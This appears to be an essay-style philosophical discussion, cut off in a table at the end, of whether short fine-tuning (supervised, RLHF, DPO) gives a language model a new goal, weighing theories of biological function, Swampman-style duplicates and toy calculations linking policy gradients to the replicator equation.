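# Whether a short fine-tuning history gives a neural network a new goal

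## The question and the ideas it needs

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by training the network on text in stages. In the first stage, usually the largest, the network learns to predict how a piece of writing continues. In later stages, which can be brief, developers adjust the same weights until the network answers questions helpfully, truthfully or successfully. People often say the resulting model is trying to help or wants to get the answer right. Whether a short period of further training can give a network a new goal depends partly on what changes inside the network and partly on where goals come from.

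Philosophers already disagree about a close relative of this question. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that tuning a network on human preferences can give some of its internal states a function that reaches outside language, namely to track how things are in the world. When the judges prefer true answers, the tuning selects states that help to produce true answers, and the success of those states then depends on the facts and not only on patterns of words. Jumbly Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it "odd to claim that a relatively marginal procedure" could separate a network whose states are about something from a network whose states are about nothing. The impressive abilities that make anyone ask the question, Grindrod points out, come from the first stage of training and not from the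 tuning. (The dates overlap because *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) is the journal version of a draft that had circulated since April 2023, and Coelho Mollo and Millière added a reply to Grindrod along the way.)

They disagree about meaning, and specifically about whether anything inside a chatbot is really about dogs or uranium. But the dispute depends on the premise that a modest amount of training can give a network a standard of success it did not have before. That premise also matters for goals, because a goal is a standard of success too. If fine-tuning can supply a standard for meaning, it may also be able to supply a goal, and if Grindrod is right to find the first idea odd, the same doubt should apply to the second.

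### The stages of training

The network works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or bits of words such as "-ing". At each point in a text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that did come next, and shifts the weights so that this token would get a little more probability in that context and the others a little less. The quantity that the program tries to reduce is the next-token loss:

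$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $p$ is the probability the network gave it based on all the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the text. Suppose a document contains the words "the heart pumps blood". A network that gave "blood" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 at that position (with natural logarithms), and a network that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If the document said that the heart pumps lemonade, the network would need to give "lemonade" a high probability to get a low loss. A network with no training beyond this is called a base model. It can write fluently on almost any subject, but it may well follow a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet.

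Fine-tuning is any further training on a narrower signal, and it produces a tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning changes the text but keeps the same form of feedback. Developers pair instructions with good answers and train the network to reproduce the answers, so the feedback at each position is still the correct next token. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Patrick Butlin, 2022) treats next-word prediction and supervised learning as closely related because both specify the correct output for each input. In both, the network's outputs during training also have no effect on what it receives next.

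Preference tuning doesn't require anyone to write an ideal answer. Judges see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the judges' preferences, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses no separate reward model and trains the language model to make the preferred response in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable. Both methods also keep the network fairly close to its earlier behaviour. The training signal comes from comparisons between answers, and the judges need not explain their choices.

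In reinforcement learning, which includes RLHF but not DPO, the network produces its own answer and receives a numerical reward for it. The reward can come from a reward model, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Training makes answers that earn more reward more likely. OpenAI, for example, made InstructGPT by training the base model GPT-3 further in this way, rewarding generally good responses as judged by human users. A single reward may cover several hundred tokens without showing which of them earned it. Each token the network produces becomes part of the input for the next, so an early token can also raise the reward through its effect on later ones. On Butlin's account, having goals depends on sensitivity to such effects.

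Grindrod's word "marginal" fits some models better than others. Grindrod notes that pre-training, the next-token stage, normally takes the most computing power, time and money. But in a 2026 blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote that fine-tuning had become increasingly central to what models can do. A conclusion about brief fine-tuning may therefore not apply to a model that has had a lot of it.

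### Function, malfunction and goal

Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (an end or goal), is the study of goals, purposes and the functions of things that serve them. Biologists often use teleological language. Matthew Tugby's *Teleology* gives the example of a donkey that curls up its top lip and appears to laugh. The function of the movement is to expose an organ that senses pheromones. Because this helps donkeys survive, it also helps explain why they have such lips.

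A part's function is what the part is for, which can differ from a lucky benefit it provides or from what it is doing at the moment. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of noses, which hold up glasses although nobody thinks they are for that. A heart that has stopped is malfunctioning because its function is to pump blood, but a kidney that pumps no blood is not, because pumping was never its function. Tugby, like many others, expects a theory of function to distinguish malfunction from having no function.

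A goal belongs to a whole system and is an outcome that sets the standard by which the system's behaviour succeeds or fails. Butlin uses the heart to distinguish having a goal from having a function. A heart can do its work well or badly, but it isn't an agent and doesn't pursue goals.

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Almost everyone agrees that only the pumping is a function, but accounts of function differ on why.

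The selected-effects account, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed from the 1980s on, holds that a trait's function is what earlier instances of it did that explains why the trait exists now. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and reproduce. The thumping of those hearts played no part in this, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) notes in setting out the argument. A heart too damaged to pump has the same ancestry as a healthy one, so it still has the function of pumping and can malfunction. The account also implies that a brand-new trait has no function, however useful it is. Hanzhe Dong and Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, object that this is wrong about a new mutation that lets a bacterium digest another kind of sugar.

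Robert Cummins proposed the causal-role account in 1975 to answer a different question, how a complicated system does what it does. On this account, the function of a part is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen, but the noise it makes does not. A part's function can change with the capacity being explained, so the noise does have a function relative to a clinic's capacity to detect disease with stethoscopes. Cummins also gives up the idea that a part can have a function it fails to perform. If a hole in the septum keeps a heart from moving enough blood, that heart lacks the function of circulating blood.

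On the dispositional account, in versions such as John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter's of 1987, a part's function is an effect that it is now disposed to have and that would help the system persist or succeed in its normal setting. The heart's function is to pump, because pumping helps keep an animal alive and the noise the heart makes does not. The bacterium's new ability has its function from the first day. An exact copy of a heart that formed by chance inside a living body, with no ancestors, would also have a function, though not on the selected-effects account.

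When applied to a tuned network instead of a heart, these accounts require different evidence. The selected-effects account applies only if learning can play the same role as natural selection, which many of its defenders think it can. The philosopher Nicholas Shea uses the term "stabilisation" for any process, including learning from feedback, by which a disposition persists because of its effects. An investigator would then examine the training history to find which dispositions the feedback preserved, and because of which effects. A causal-role theorist can ignore the history and study the circuits, the sets of components and connections that together carry out some identifiable computation, to see what each contributes to the network's present abilities. A dispositional theorist wants to know what the network would do across the situations it normally meets, and whether that would help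 it. Two networks with identical weights and surroundings but different pasts must have the same functions on the causal-role and dispositional accounts, but may have quite different ones on the selected-effects account.

People's intentions may give a language model a function, but they cannot settle whether tuning gave it a goal, because that claim is about what the training did to the network. Manufactured things arguably get their purposes from people. Windscreen wipers, in an example from *Function and Teleology*, are on the car because the makers wanted something that removes water. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) defends a view of this kind for AI. On this view, a chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, however it was trained, and a component has a function if it contributes to that one, even when no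 engineer knows what the component does. The comparison is with Roman marine concrete, which owes its durability in seawater to mineral structures that no Roman could have conceived of. Unlike Cummins's account, this one allows for malfunction, since the system is supposed to do what people deploy it to do. It is a reasonable view of what a chatbot is for, but it makes tuning almost irrelevant. An untouched base model deployed to answer questions would have the same function, and a tuned model would get a new function as soon as someone put it to a new use.

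### A new function, a new goal, a represented goal

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a toy case that helps to separate claims that are easily confused. It starts with a network that already follows instructions. Judges compare pairs of answers and choose solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Developers then use DPO to train the network on those choices.

Part of the network might therefore have a new function. If a pattern of activity inside the network varies with whether a city is a capital, and the tuning preserves the pattern's influence because it helps produce true answers about capitals, then the pattern may have acquired the function of tracking which cities are capitals. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a conclusion of this kind.

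A stronger claim is that the whole network now has the goal of answering truthfully. A false answer would then be a failure by the network to achieve something it was pursuing, whereas on the weaker claim it would be at most a fault in one of the parts. A network can perform functions without having a goal. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It performs the function of classifying images, and it may well have internal patterns associated with pictures of pandas, but on Butlin's account it has no goal.

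A separate claim is that the network represents the goal, meaning that it contains a state which stands for truthful answering as the thing to bring about, and that this state guides its outputs. A system might have a goal without any such state. Butlin says explicitly that the account is not about having a goal in mind, and it seems to allow that an animal has a goal when it presses a lever for food out of learned habit, without thinking of the food. A network can also represent a goal without having that goal itself. For example, a base model predicting the next line of a prison novel may need to represent a character's goal of escaping.

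Careful writers switch between these claims. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the wider functions they have in mind as "broader, more abstract goals that the model is tasked with achieving", although their argument concerns internal states. Grindrod restates the argument in terms of a function that the system as a whole must have. Such wording does little harm in a debate about meaning, but in a debate about goals it can lead readers to mistake evidence that tuning gave some component a new function for evidence that the network now has a goal.

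This question does not concern consciousness or moral status. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that having states with representational content is enough for a mind, for understanding or for consciousness, and Grindrod sets sentience and consciousness aside. Butlin seeks only the most basic distinction between agents and everything else, and treats emotion and reflection on one's own motives as inessential to agency, so a network could have a goal in this sense without feeling anything.

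## Whether training a network is a form of selection

On the selected-effects account, tuning gives a network new functions only if the tuning selected something. Training adjusts numbers in a file, and it isn't obvious that this is the same kind of process as natural selection. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that current language models have real trouble meeting the account's requirement for a history of selection, and that few people have examined this problem. How serious the problem is depends on what counts as selection, and philosophers have tightened and loosened those criteria several times since the 1970s.

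### From Wright to Garson

The account began as an answer to the puzzle of how a trait's effect can explain why the trait exists. Honeybees have stingers because stingers protect the colony, but protecting the colony is an effect of having stingers, and an effect can't produce its own cause. The philosopher Justin Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, credits the biologist Francisco Ayala with answering in 1970 that honeybees have stingers because of what earlier stingers did.

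Larry Wright offered a more general version in 1973. Roughly, a thing has a function if something it did in the past helps explain why it is still there. This covers both hearts and learned habits, but Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that it covers too much. Suppose a hose in a laboratory leaks a poisonous gas, and the leak persists because the gas knocks out every scientist who comes to fix it. On Wright's definition, the function of the leak is to knock out scientists. Similarly, a stick that floats down a stream and gets pinned to a rock by the backwash it creates would have the function of creating that backwash.

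Neander and Millikan, in 1983 and 1984, independently closed this gap by requiring that the trait was selected *for* the effect, over some alternative. The leak in the laboratory persisted, but it was the only one, so it was not selected over less poisonous leaks.

This requirement does not refer to genes. Millikan allowed that a learned behaviour such as a handshake can have a function, because people tend to repeat behaviours that bring a reward. The comparison between learning and selection is much older than the philosophical work on functions. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, trace it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1905 "Law of Effect", under which reinforcement preserves some behaviours and extinguishes others.

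Millikan did require something like copying, however, and parts of a brain don't copy themselves. One area of a reader's brain responds to written words that fit the spelling rules of the reader's language. Writing is too recent for evolution to have built an area for it, yet neuroscientists say the area is for recognising words. Millikan would say the area has a derived function, which a thing gets from the mechanism that made it. If a chameleon turns a colour that no chameleon has turned before, the new colour is for camouflage because the skin mechanism that produced it is. Garson objects that nobody can tell which mechanism would give the reading area its function. It might be one for recognising shapes, for communicating, or for tracking correlations of any kind.

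Garson's alternative, the generalised selected-effects theory, does not require traits to be copied. It defines a trait's function as the activity that led to its being reproduced *or retained* more than others in a population. Neurons have no offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do, and on this theory that is enough to give them functions. Garson's main argument is that philosophers accepted the older theory because it explains why a trait exists and allows the trait to malfunction, and the generalised theory does both without requiring copying.

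It also brings back a version of Boorse's problem. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet nobody thinks a rock that erodes has malfunctioned. Garson replied that the rocks aren't a population, because members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting, and each rock wears away on its own. Brandon Conley then suggested putting the rocks in a rock tumbler, and Peter Schulte imagined them smashing into one another on their way down a mountain. In a later paper, Garson accepts these examples and adds the condition that members of a population must affect one another by using shared resources, which rocks that grind one another down don't do.

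Two details of these definitions matter for neural networks. The 2012 version covers only biological populations, which would exclude a computer program, but the later version drops this restriction, and Garson suggests that even social institutions may acquire functions in this way. The definitions also emphasize interaction, and Garson admits that this excludes a case most biologists would call natural selection. If two strains of bacteria live in one test tube with unlimited food and one divides faster, its share of the bacteria will grow. But the strains don't form a population on Garson's definition, because neither affects how well the other does.

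### The objection from direct alteration

Fine-tuning seems to fail these tests. There is only one network, and each training step overwrites its weights, so there are no competing networks from which the best could survive. The program also calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss or raise the reward, and moves the weight that way, so improvement doesn't depend on a good variant turning up. García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe natural selection as a passive filter that only blocks or lets through traits organisms have already produced. They mean this as a criticism of the selected-effects account, but it also shows how little a gradient step resembles selection.

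A mathematical similarity slightly weakens the contrast between training and natural selection. Suppose a genome were a list of continuous numbers, tiny mutations were equally likely in every direction, the standard of fitness were fixed, and fitter variants were more likely to spread. The average successful mutation would then point along the gradient of fitness, which is the direction gradient ascent follows. But almost any process that responds only to the local slope of a quantity will follow that slope on average, so this agreement is weak evidence that the two processes are the same.

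Training recipes do form a population. Companies try many of them, keep those whose models score well and build the next recipes from them. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models this process with the Wright–Fisher equations, a standard tool for tracking the frequencies of types in a population of fixed size. Even on Millikan's terms, such a process could give functions to features of recipes. But if a company took one base model and tuned it once, there would be no competing recipes to select among, and the question is what that one run did.

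Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about how experience shapes the brain. Selectionists hold that the brain first grows a surplus of synapses, the connections between neurons, more or less at random, and that activity then determines which ones survive. The best-known evidence comes from kittens. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for the first months of life, and afterwards the great majority of these cells responded only to the other eye. The connections from the open eye had displaced those from the closed one. Disuse can't explain the change, because kittens reared in complete darkness kept roughly the normal proportion of cells that respond to both eyes.

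Constructionists hold that activity mostly builds connections where the brain needs them. Their model is Donald Hebb's 1949 rule that a synapse gets stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, which doesn't require any other synapse to weaken. Selection and construction both occur, often together, and nobody knows which is more common. The kittens also showed construction, since the connections from the open eye grew longer and more branched than normal.

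Garson holds that selection among synapses can create a new function, but that "at best, neural construction only serves to amplify existing functions." A synapse that strengthens through use, without affecting the survival of any other, has not been selected over anything. If construction did create new functions, almost every lasting change in the brain would have one, including the changes that sustain epileptic seizures, and this would repeat the problem of Boorse's hose on a small scale.

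At the level of individual weights, fine-tuning looks much more like construction than selection. It changes the weights' values without eliminating or replacing any weights, and one value can rise without another falling. Hebb's rule is also an imperfect comparison, because it strengthens connections between neurons that are active together regardless of the outcome, whereas a gradient step depends on a measure of success. Still, if Garson is right about synapses, it would be hard to argue that a weight gets a new function merely because the training program changed it.

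But Garson also applies the test to behaviours. In Garson's main example, drug addiction strengthens drug-taking over other behaviours because drug-taking releases dopamine. That is enough to give the behaviour a function, even if every change at the synapses is Hebbian. The later paper makes the same claim about an infant that learns by trial and error which cry brings its father. Behaviours can therefore compete even when the machinery underneath is built directly. If this is true of an infant's cries, it could also be true of a network's answers, so the absence of competing weights doesn't settle whether training is a form of selection.

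### Feedback without competition

Nicholas Shea's account does not require a population, or any competition among a learner's dispositions. Shea agrees that Wright's definition is too broad but doubts that any single condition will repair it, and instead lists the acceptable processes: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contribution to an organism's own survival. A leaking hose involves none of these. As Butlin explains, Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it produces complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes in varied circumstances.

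A critic could fairly say that a list is not an explanation, and that Shea has only written down the cases that people already accept. Butlin goes some way towards saying what the cases have in common. Natural selection and learning both have five elements:

- an entity whose features can persist or change (a population, or a learning system);
- an environment;
- inputs from the environment to the entity;
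- outputs that affect the environment, with the entity's features determining which output follows which input;
- feedback from the environment, which determines which features persist.

A feature's function is then the effect that caused it to persist. In a fine-tuned network, the features are dispositions, or combinations of weights, and the inputs are prompts. Natural selection acts on a population, but Butlin's scheme requires only a "system", which can be a single network.

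Reinforcement learning easily fits all five elements. The network answers, a grader responds, and the response changes the network. Supervised learning fits less well, although Butlin clearly means to include it, since AlexNet gets its function from this kind of training. The fourth element is the awkward one, because when a network learns from a stored example, its prediction affects only the calculation of its own error. The prediction influences the size of the correction but not its direction, because someone fixed the right answer beforehand.

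Shea's view leaves a similar doubt. Shea says that a person who picks up a habit just by watching others, with no approval or reward, has not acquired it through feedback. Supervised fine-tuning is partly like this, since someone else wrote the answers, and partly like having a teacher mark each word. Counting the marking as feedback seems reasonable, but it stretches the idea that a disposition persists because of its effects.

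### One step of each kind of training

A small example makes the difference exact. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the network gives A with probability $p = 0.2$ and B with probability 0.8. One adjustable number controls the split, the log-odds of A:

$$\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It starts at about −1.39. A grader gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B.

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, called policy gradient, the network draws an answer. Four times in five it draws B, earns nothing, and stays as it was. One time in five it draws A, and the program raises $\theta$ by $1-p = 0.8$, which is the slope of $\ln p$ at that point. Averaged over many draws, with $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two rewards, the step is

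$$\Delta\theta = p(1-p)(r_A - r_B) = 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 0.16$$

A step of this size moves the probability of A from 0.2 to about 0.227.

In supervised fine-tuning, a person has written A as the correct answer. The program raises $\theta$ by $1-p = 0.8$ every time, and one step raises the probability of A from 0.2 to about 0.36.

The 0.8 appears in both calculations because the program uses the same formula to make A more probable in both. Reinforcement learning is slower here only because the network has to produce A before anything can reward it. If A started at a probability of 0.001, the average reinforcement step would shrink to about 0.001, while the supervised step would grow to 0.999. If A kept its original probability but the grader rewarded B instead, the reinforcement step would reverse to −0.16. The supervised step towards A would stay the same because it doesn't depend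 on what happens when the network gives an answer.

Direct preference optimisation falls between the two. When A is judged better than B, the first step in this example raises $\theta$ by half of a strength setting that the developers choose. With the setting at 1, $\theta$ rises by 0.5 and the probability of A rises to about 0.29. The size of that first step doesn't depend on how often the network gives A. But the judgment compares two actual answers, which may or may not have come from the network being trained.

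### The replicator equation

Evolutionary theorists describe selection among types with the replicator equation. If type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of a population and has fitness $r_i$, and $\bar r$ is the average fitness, then

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

A type that does better than average grows, and the more of it there is, the more there is to grow.

One version of policy gradient obeys the same equation. The ordinary version measures the size of a step by how far $\theta$ moves. The natural gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) works through the algebra for any number of options. With two answers, the ordinary gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$. The natural gradient divides this by $p(1-p)$, a measure of how sensitive the probabilities are to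 $\theta$, so $\theta$ changes at the rate $r_A - r_B$. Since $p$ changes $p(1-p)$ times as fast as $\theta$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$$

This is the replicator equation for two types, because with two types $r_A - \bar r = (1-p)(r_A - r_B)$.

The match also holds for whole steps. A natural-gradient step of size 1 multiplies each answer's probability by $e$ raised to the power of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) sets out this form of the update. In the example, the probability of A rises from 0.2 to about 0.40. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) gives the standard formula for selection, which multiplies each type's share of the population by its fitness and divides by the average fitness. If a population has 200 organisms of type A and 800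 of type B, and each A leaves on average 2.718 offspring for every one that a B leaves, the next generation is also about 40 per cent A.

The replicator equation can describe a single individual that keeps changing how often it takes each action, as well as a population. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) includes a 1997 theorem by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin that derives replicator dynamics from a simple reinforcement learning rule, in the limit of very small steps.

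Actual fine-tuning differs from this in several ways. Developers mostly use variants of the ordinary gradient, which *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* calls a "warped" version of the replicator equation. In the example, ordinary gradient ascent changes $p$ at a rate of $[p(1-p)]^2$, or about 0.026, where the replicator equation gives 0.16. When two answers are equally good and better than average, the replicator equation keeps the ratio between them fixed, but under the ordinary gradient the more common answer pulls ahead. Reinforcement learning on language models usually also penalises drift from the starting model. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives replicator-like dynamics that include this penalty, which works against any answer that has become more common than it was at the start. A real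 network also shares its weights across prompts, so a change that favours one answer shifts thousands of others.

The larger difficulty is that an equation can't show that something is selection. Bayes's rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis on new evidence, also multiplies each share by a factor and rescales, and nobody concludes that hypotheses have functions. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) makes a similar point about the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission:

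$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathrm{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

Here $z$ is the trait and $w$ is fitness. The split describes the change but doesn't reveal what caused it. For example, the supervised step multiplied A's share by about 1.79 and B's by about 0.80. If we treat those numbers as fitnesses, the whole change counts as selection, even though the network never gave an answer or received a reward for one.

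Researchers now describe fine-tuning in terms of selection, but that alone does little to show that it is a form of selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track traits that become more common even though the reward doesn't target them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) measures which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Both are useful for studying what a training run selected for, once there is reason to think that it selected anything.

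The mathematics does separate the two methods in one respect. The natural-gradient version of the supervised step towards A is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 1-p$$

The supervised rate does not include the factor $p$. As A becomes rarer, the supervised rate rises towards 1, while the replicator rate falls towards zero because selection can only multiply what is already there. Supervised training brings in an answer from outside, which in a population would be immigration rather than selection.

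### Which methods count

On a strict reading, selection needs competing variants whose own effects decide which of them lasts. For Garson, they must also compete by using something they share. In a network, the chance to answer is a better candidate for this shared resource than probability. Answer A can gain only the probability that answer B loses, but that is true of any shares that add up to 1, including those of the two strains of bacteria that Garson refuses to call a population. The chance to answer is limited because the network gives one answer at a time, so whenever it gives B, A can't earn a reward. An infant's cries compete for its one voice in the same way. If Garson accepts the infant, it is hard to see a principled reason to refuse the network, apart from its not being alive.

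Reinforcement learning, including RLHF, therefore counts as selection on the strict reading, though it selects among ways of answering rather than among weights. Direct preference optimisation counts when the network itself wrote the judged answers, because each pair then compares two things the network did, even though the comparison took place before the weights changed. When another model or a person wrote the answers, the network is learning from a comparison of outputs that were not its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière's toy case uses this method, so whether it involves strict selection depends on who wrote the answers that the judges compared.

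Supervised fine-tuning counts as selection only on the wide reading of Shea and Butlin, where correction by feedback is enough, and even there it fits least well. An exception is the common practice of having a network write many answers, keeping those that pass a test, and fine-tuning the network on them. The fine-tuning is ordinary supervised training, but the network produced the variants and their success determined which ones it learned from, so this is also selection in the strict sense.

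Next-token training and supervised fine-tuning give feedback of the same form, so either both count as selection or neither does. This makes it hard to use the wide reading to show that tuning is special. If correction towards a fixed target can confer functions, the base model had a vast history of it before tuning began. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something close to this, and argue that in limited domains pre-training alone may select internal states whose content concerns the world. On the strict reading, reinforcement learning introduces a kind of history that the base model lacked, but supervised tuning does not. On that reading, supervised tuning can't even amplify functions in Garson's sense, because next-token training gave the base model none to amplify.

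## How long a history is enough

A training process can be of the right kind to give a network new functions but too brief to do so. A developer may spend months training a network to predict the next token and a few days tuning it, so prediction makes up nearly all of the tuned model's history. Grindrod's objection is the best-known version of this worry, although it is less about length than it first seems.

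### What is odd about a marginal procedure

Grindrod gives two pieces of evidence that the abilities which impress people come from pre-training. Anyone who used GPT-3 as a chatbot before it was tuned could see how capable it already was. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, the untuned model also beat the previous best results on a range of language tasks, including those of fine-tuned models. Developers had been fine-tuning models for years by then, mostly to improve their results on particular tasks. Drawing the line at tuning would put it at a step that has little to do with the abilities which impress people.

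Grindrod concludes that philosophers have been applying the wrong sort of theory to language models. Theories of how mental states get their content don't fit these models, but a model's words can still have meaning because they belong to a language people already use. Grindrod does not think that pre-training makes a model's states about anything, since a network trained on an elaborate invented language in which no word referred to anything would probably also become very good at predicting the next token. Nor does Grindrod claim that a system has to reach some level of performance before its states can be about anything.

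A model can use the word "Birmingham" with the meaning that English speakers have given it, but there is no obvious shared set of goals from which it could take one in the same way. If tuning is too slight to supply a standard of success, and pre-training supplies the wrong one, the tuned model lacks the goal that people attribute to it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's capability is separate from what counts as success for it, so a small change in capability can come with a completely new standard of success. This seems right as a general point. A copyist whose job is to reproduce documents exactly, mistakes included, is correct to write 1067 as the date of the Battle of Hastings if that is the date in the document. If the employer asks the next day for factual errors to be corrected, writing 1067 becomes a mistake, even though the copyist's handwriting, vocabulary and knowledge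 of history haven't changed.

However, the copyist understood the new instruction and agreed to follow it, whereas training only changes a network's weights. The example therefore shows that a standard *could* change without much change in ability, but leaves open whether tuning does change it. To show that it does, Coelho Mollo and Millière need their further premise that selection creates standards, and the tuning must also have selected something.

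The toy network with two answers, A and B, shows how a new training signal can leave a network unchanged. Its average reinforcement step towards a rewarded A was $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of A. If the base model already answers A every time, then $p = 1$ and the step is zero. The graders have applied a new standard to thousands of answers, but the network is the same as before. Any standard in this case belongs to the graders. A new training signal gives the network a new history only if the signal changes something, or at least keeps something from changing.

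The reply removes Grindrod's reason for thinking the idea odd, but it doesn't show that any actual tuning run has given a network a new standard. It also leaves a worry that Grindrod doesn't quite state, which is that a procedure capable of creating functions might still be so brief that it creates hardly any.

### Swampman and two lucky networks

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson published a famous thought experiment about whether thought and meaning depend on history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. The strike destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that the copy can't recognise anybody, since it has never met anyone, and that it doesn't mean anything by its words.

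Defenders of selected-effects functions must likewise say that the copy's heart has no function, because it has no ancestors, and so couldn't malfunction if it stopped. Many people think this refutes the account. Others accept the result and point out that theories of function were made to explain actual hearts, not hypothetical ones created by lightning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss two machine versions in the June 2025 draft of *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Swamp LLM has the weights of a trained language model by chance, without any training. In Lucky Pre-Training, next-token training alone happens to produce the weights that another network reached through preference tuning. The lucky network has had plenty of training, but no one has rewarded it for a true answer.

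The coincidence is even less likely than Davidson's might sound. A fairly small model with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, a number with about 4.8 billion digits. When somebody downloads the weights of a tuned model, however, the new file has those weights *because* the old one did, so on most versions of the account it inherits the old one's functions, much as a child's heart inherits the function of its parents' hearts.

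Lucky Pre-Training is the more useful case here because it holds everything fixed except the tuning. The two networks have identical weights, so they would give the same answers with the same probabilities. If only the tuned network has the function of answering truthfully, having that function makes no difference to how it will behave. The function can still explain how the tuned network came to have its weights. The lucky network's answers match the facts that the graders cared about only by chance.

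If two identical networks can have different goals because their histories differ, that is a problem for anyone who wants "the model has the goal of answering truthfully" to predict behaviour. Someone deciding which network to trust with a medical question would have no reason to prefer either. It is less of a problem if the claim is meant to set a standard for judging what the network does. Of two identical pieces of metal, one can be a key made for somebody's front door and the other a scrap that fell off a lathe. If neither opens the lock, only the key was cut badly.

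Coelho Mollo and Millière qualify the verdict on the duplicates by adding that even a brief learning history begins to establish functions, so a swamp duplicate would lack them only at first. They cite Shea's 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, for this claim, and Shea's conditions partly support it. Shea counts learning from feedback and contributing to one's own survival among the processes that create functions, so a swamp creature can acquire functions without having descendants. It can start as soon as one of its dispositions persists because of what that disposition did. But Shea's conditions don't specify a number of trials or a length of time, so we can't tell from them whether "brief" means an afternoon of learning or a single reward.

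They also apply differently to a machine. Swampman has to eat. If he reaches for food and stays alive as a result, the reaching has contributed to his survival, even if he learned nothing from the meal. Swamp LLM is a file, which doesn't need to do anything to persist (although its owner may delete it if its answers are bad). That leaves learning, and a duplicate that happens to be good from the start has less to learn from feedback, so it will take longer to build up much of a history. If it already gives the rewarded answer with a probability of 0.99, the average reinforcement step is $0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 0.01, whereas a mediocre network with a probability of 0.5 gets a step of 0.25.

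### One step, many steps

On the selected-effects account, a brand-new trait has no function, and García-Valdecasas and Deacon ask whether a new organ would become functional only in the next generation. A network's disposition can acquire a function sooner than that. When the network first happens to give answer A and earns a reward, giving A has no function yet. The program then raises the probability of A, and from that point the disposition to give A is as strong as it is partly because giving A earned a reward.

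Whether this one step confers a function may depend on a threshold, an amount of selection below which a disposition has no function. It is hard to find a threshold that isn't arbitrary. García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe a 1992 proposal by Paul Griffiths that tries to avoid this problem. To have a function, a trait must have contributed to its own prevalence during the last evolutionarily significant period, which is one long enough that the trait would probably have regressed somewhat if it had contributed nothing. The length would then depend on how fast useless traits decay in that kind of organism.

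The idea is hard to apply to fine-tuning because weights don't decay as cavefish eyes do. Mutations arise in every generation of cavefish, and if sight is no use, selection doesn't remove the ones that damage it. A network's abilities mostly persist unless the training program changes the weights that support them. There is some decay, since some programs shrink all weights slightly at each step, and training on one task can damage performance on another. But an ability can easily survive a short fine-tuning run intact without having helped at all. No period would then be long enough to count under Griffiths's test, and most short runs would create functions only where they changed something.

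Another answer is that functions come in degrees, which we can roughly measure with the toy network. As before, the network starts with a probability of 0.2 for A, and the grader rewards only A. The last column shows how much of A's current probability has been added since the rewards began.

| Average steps | Probability of A | Share due to reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 12% |
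| 5 | 0.40 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 71% |

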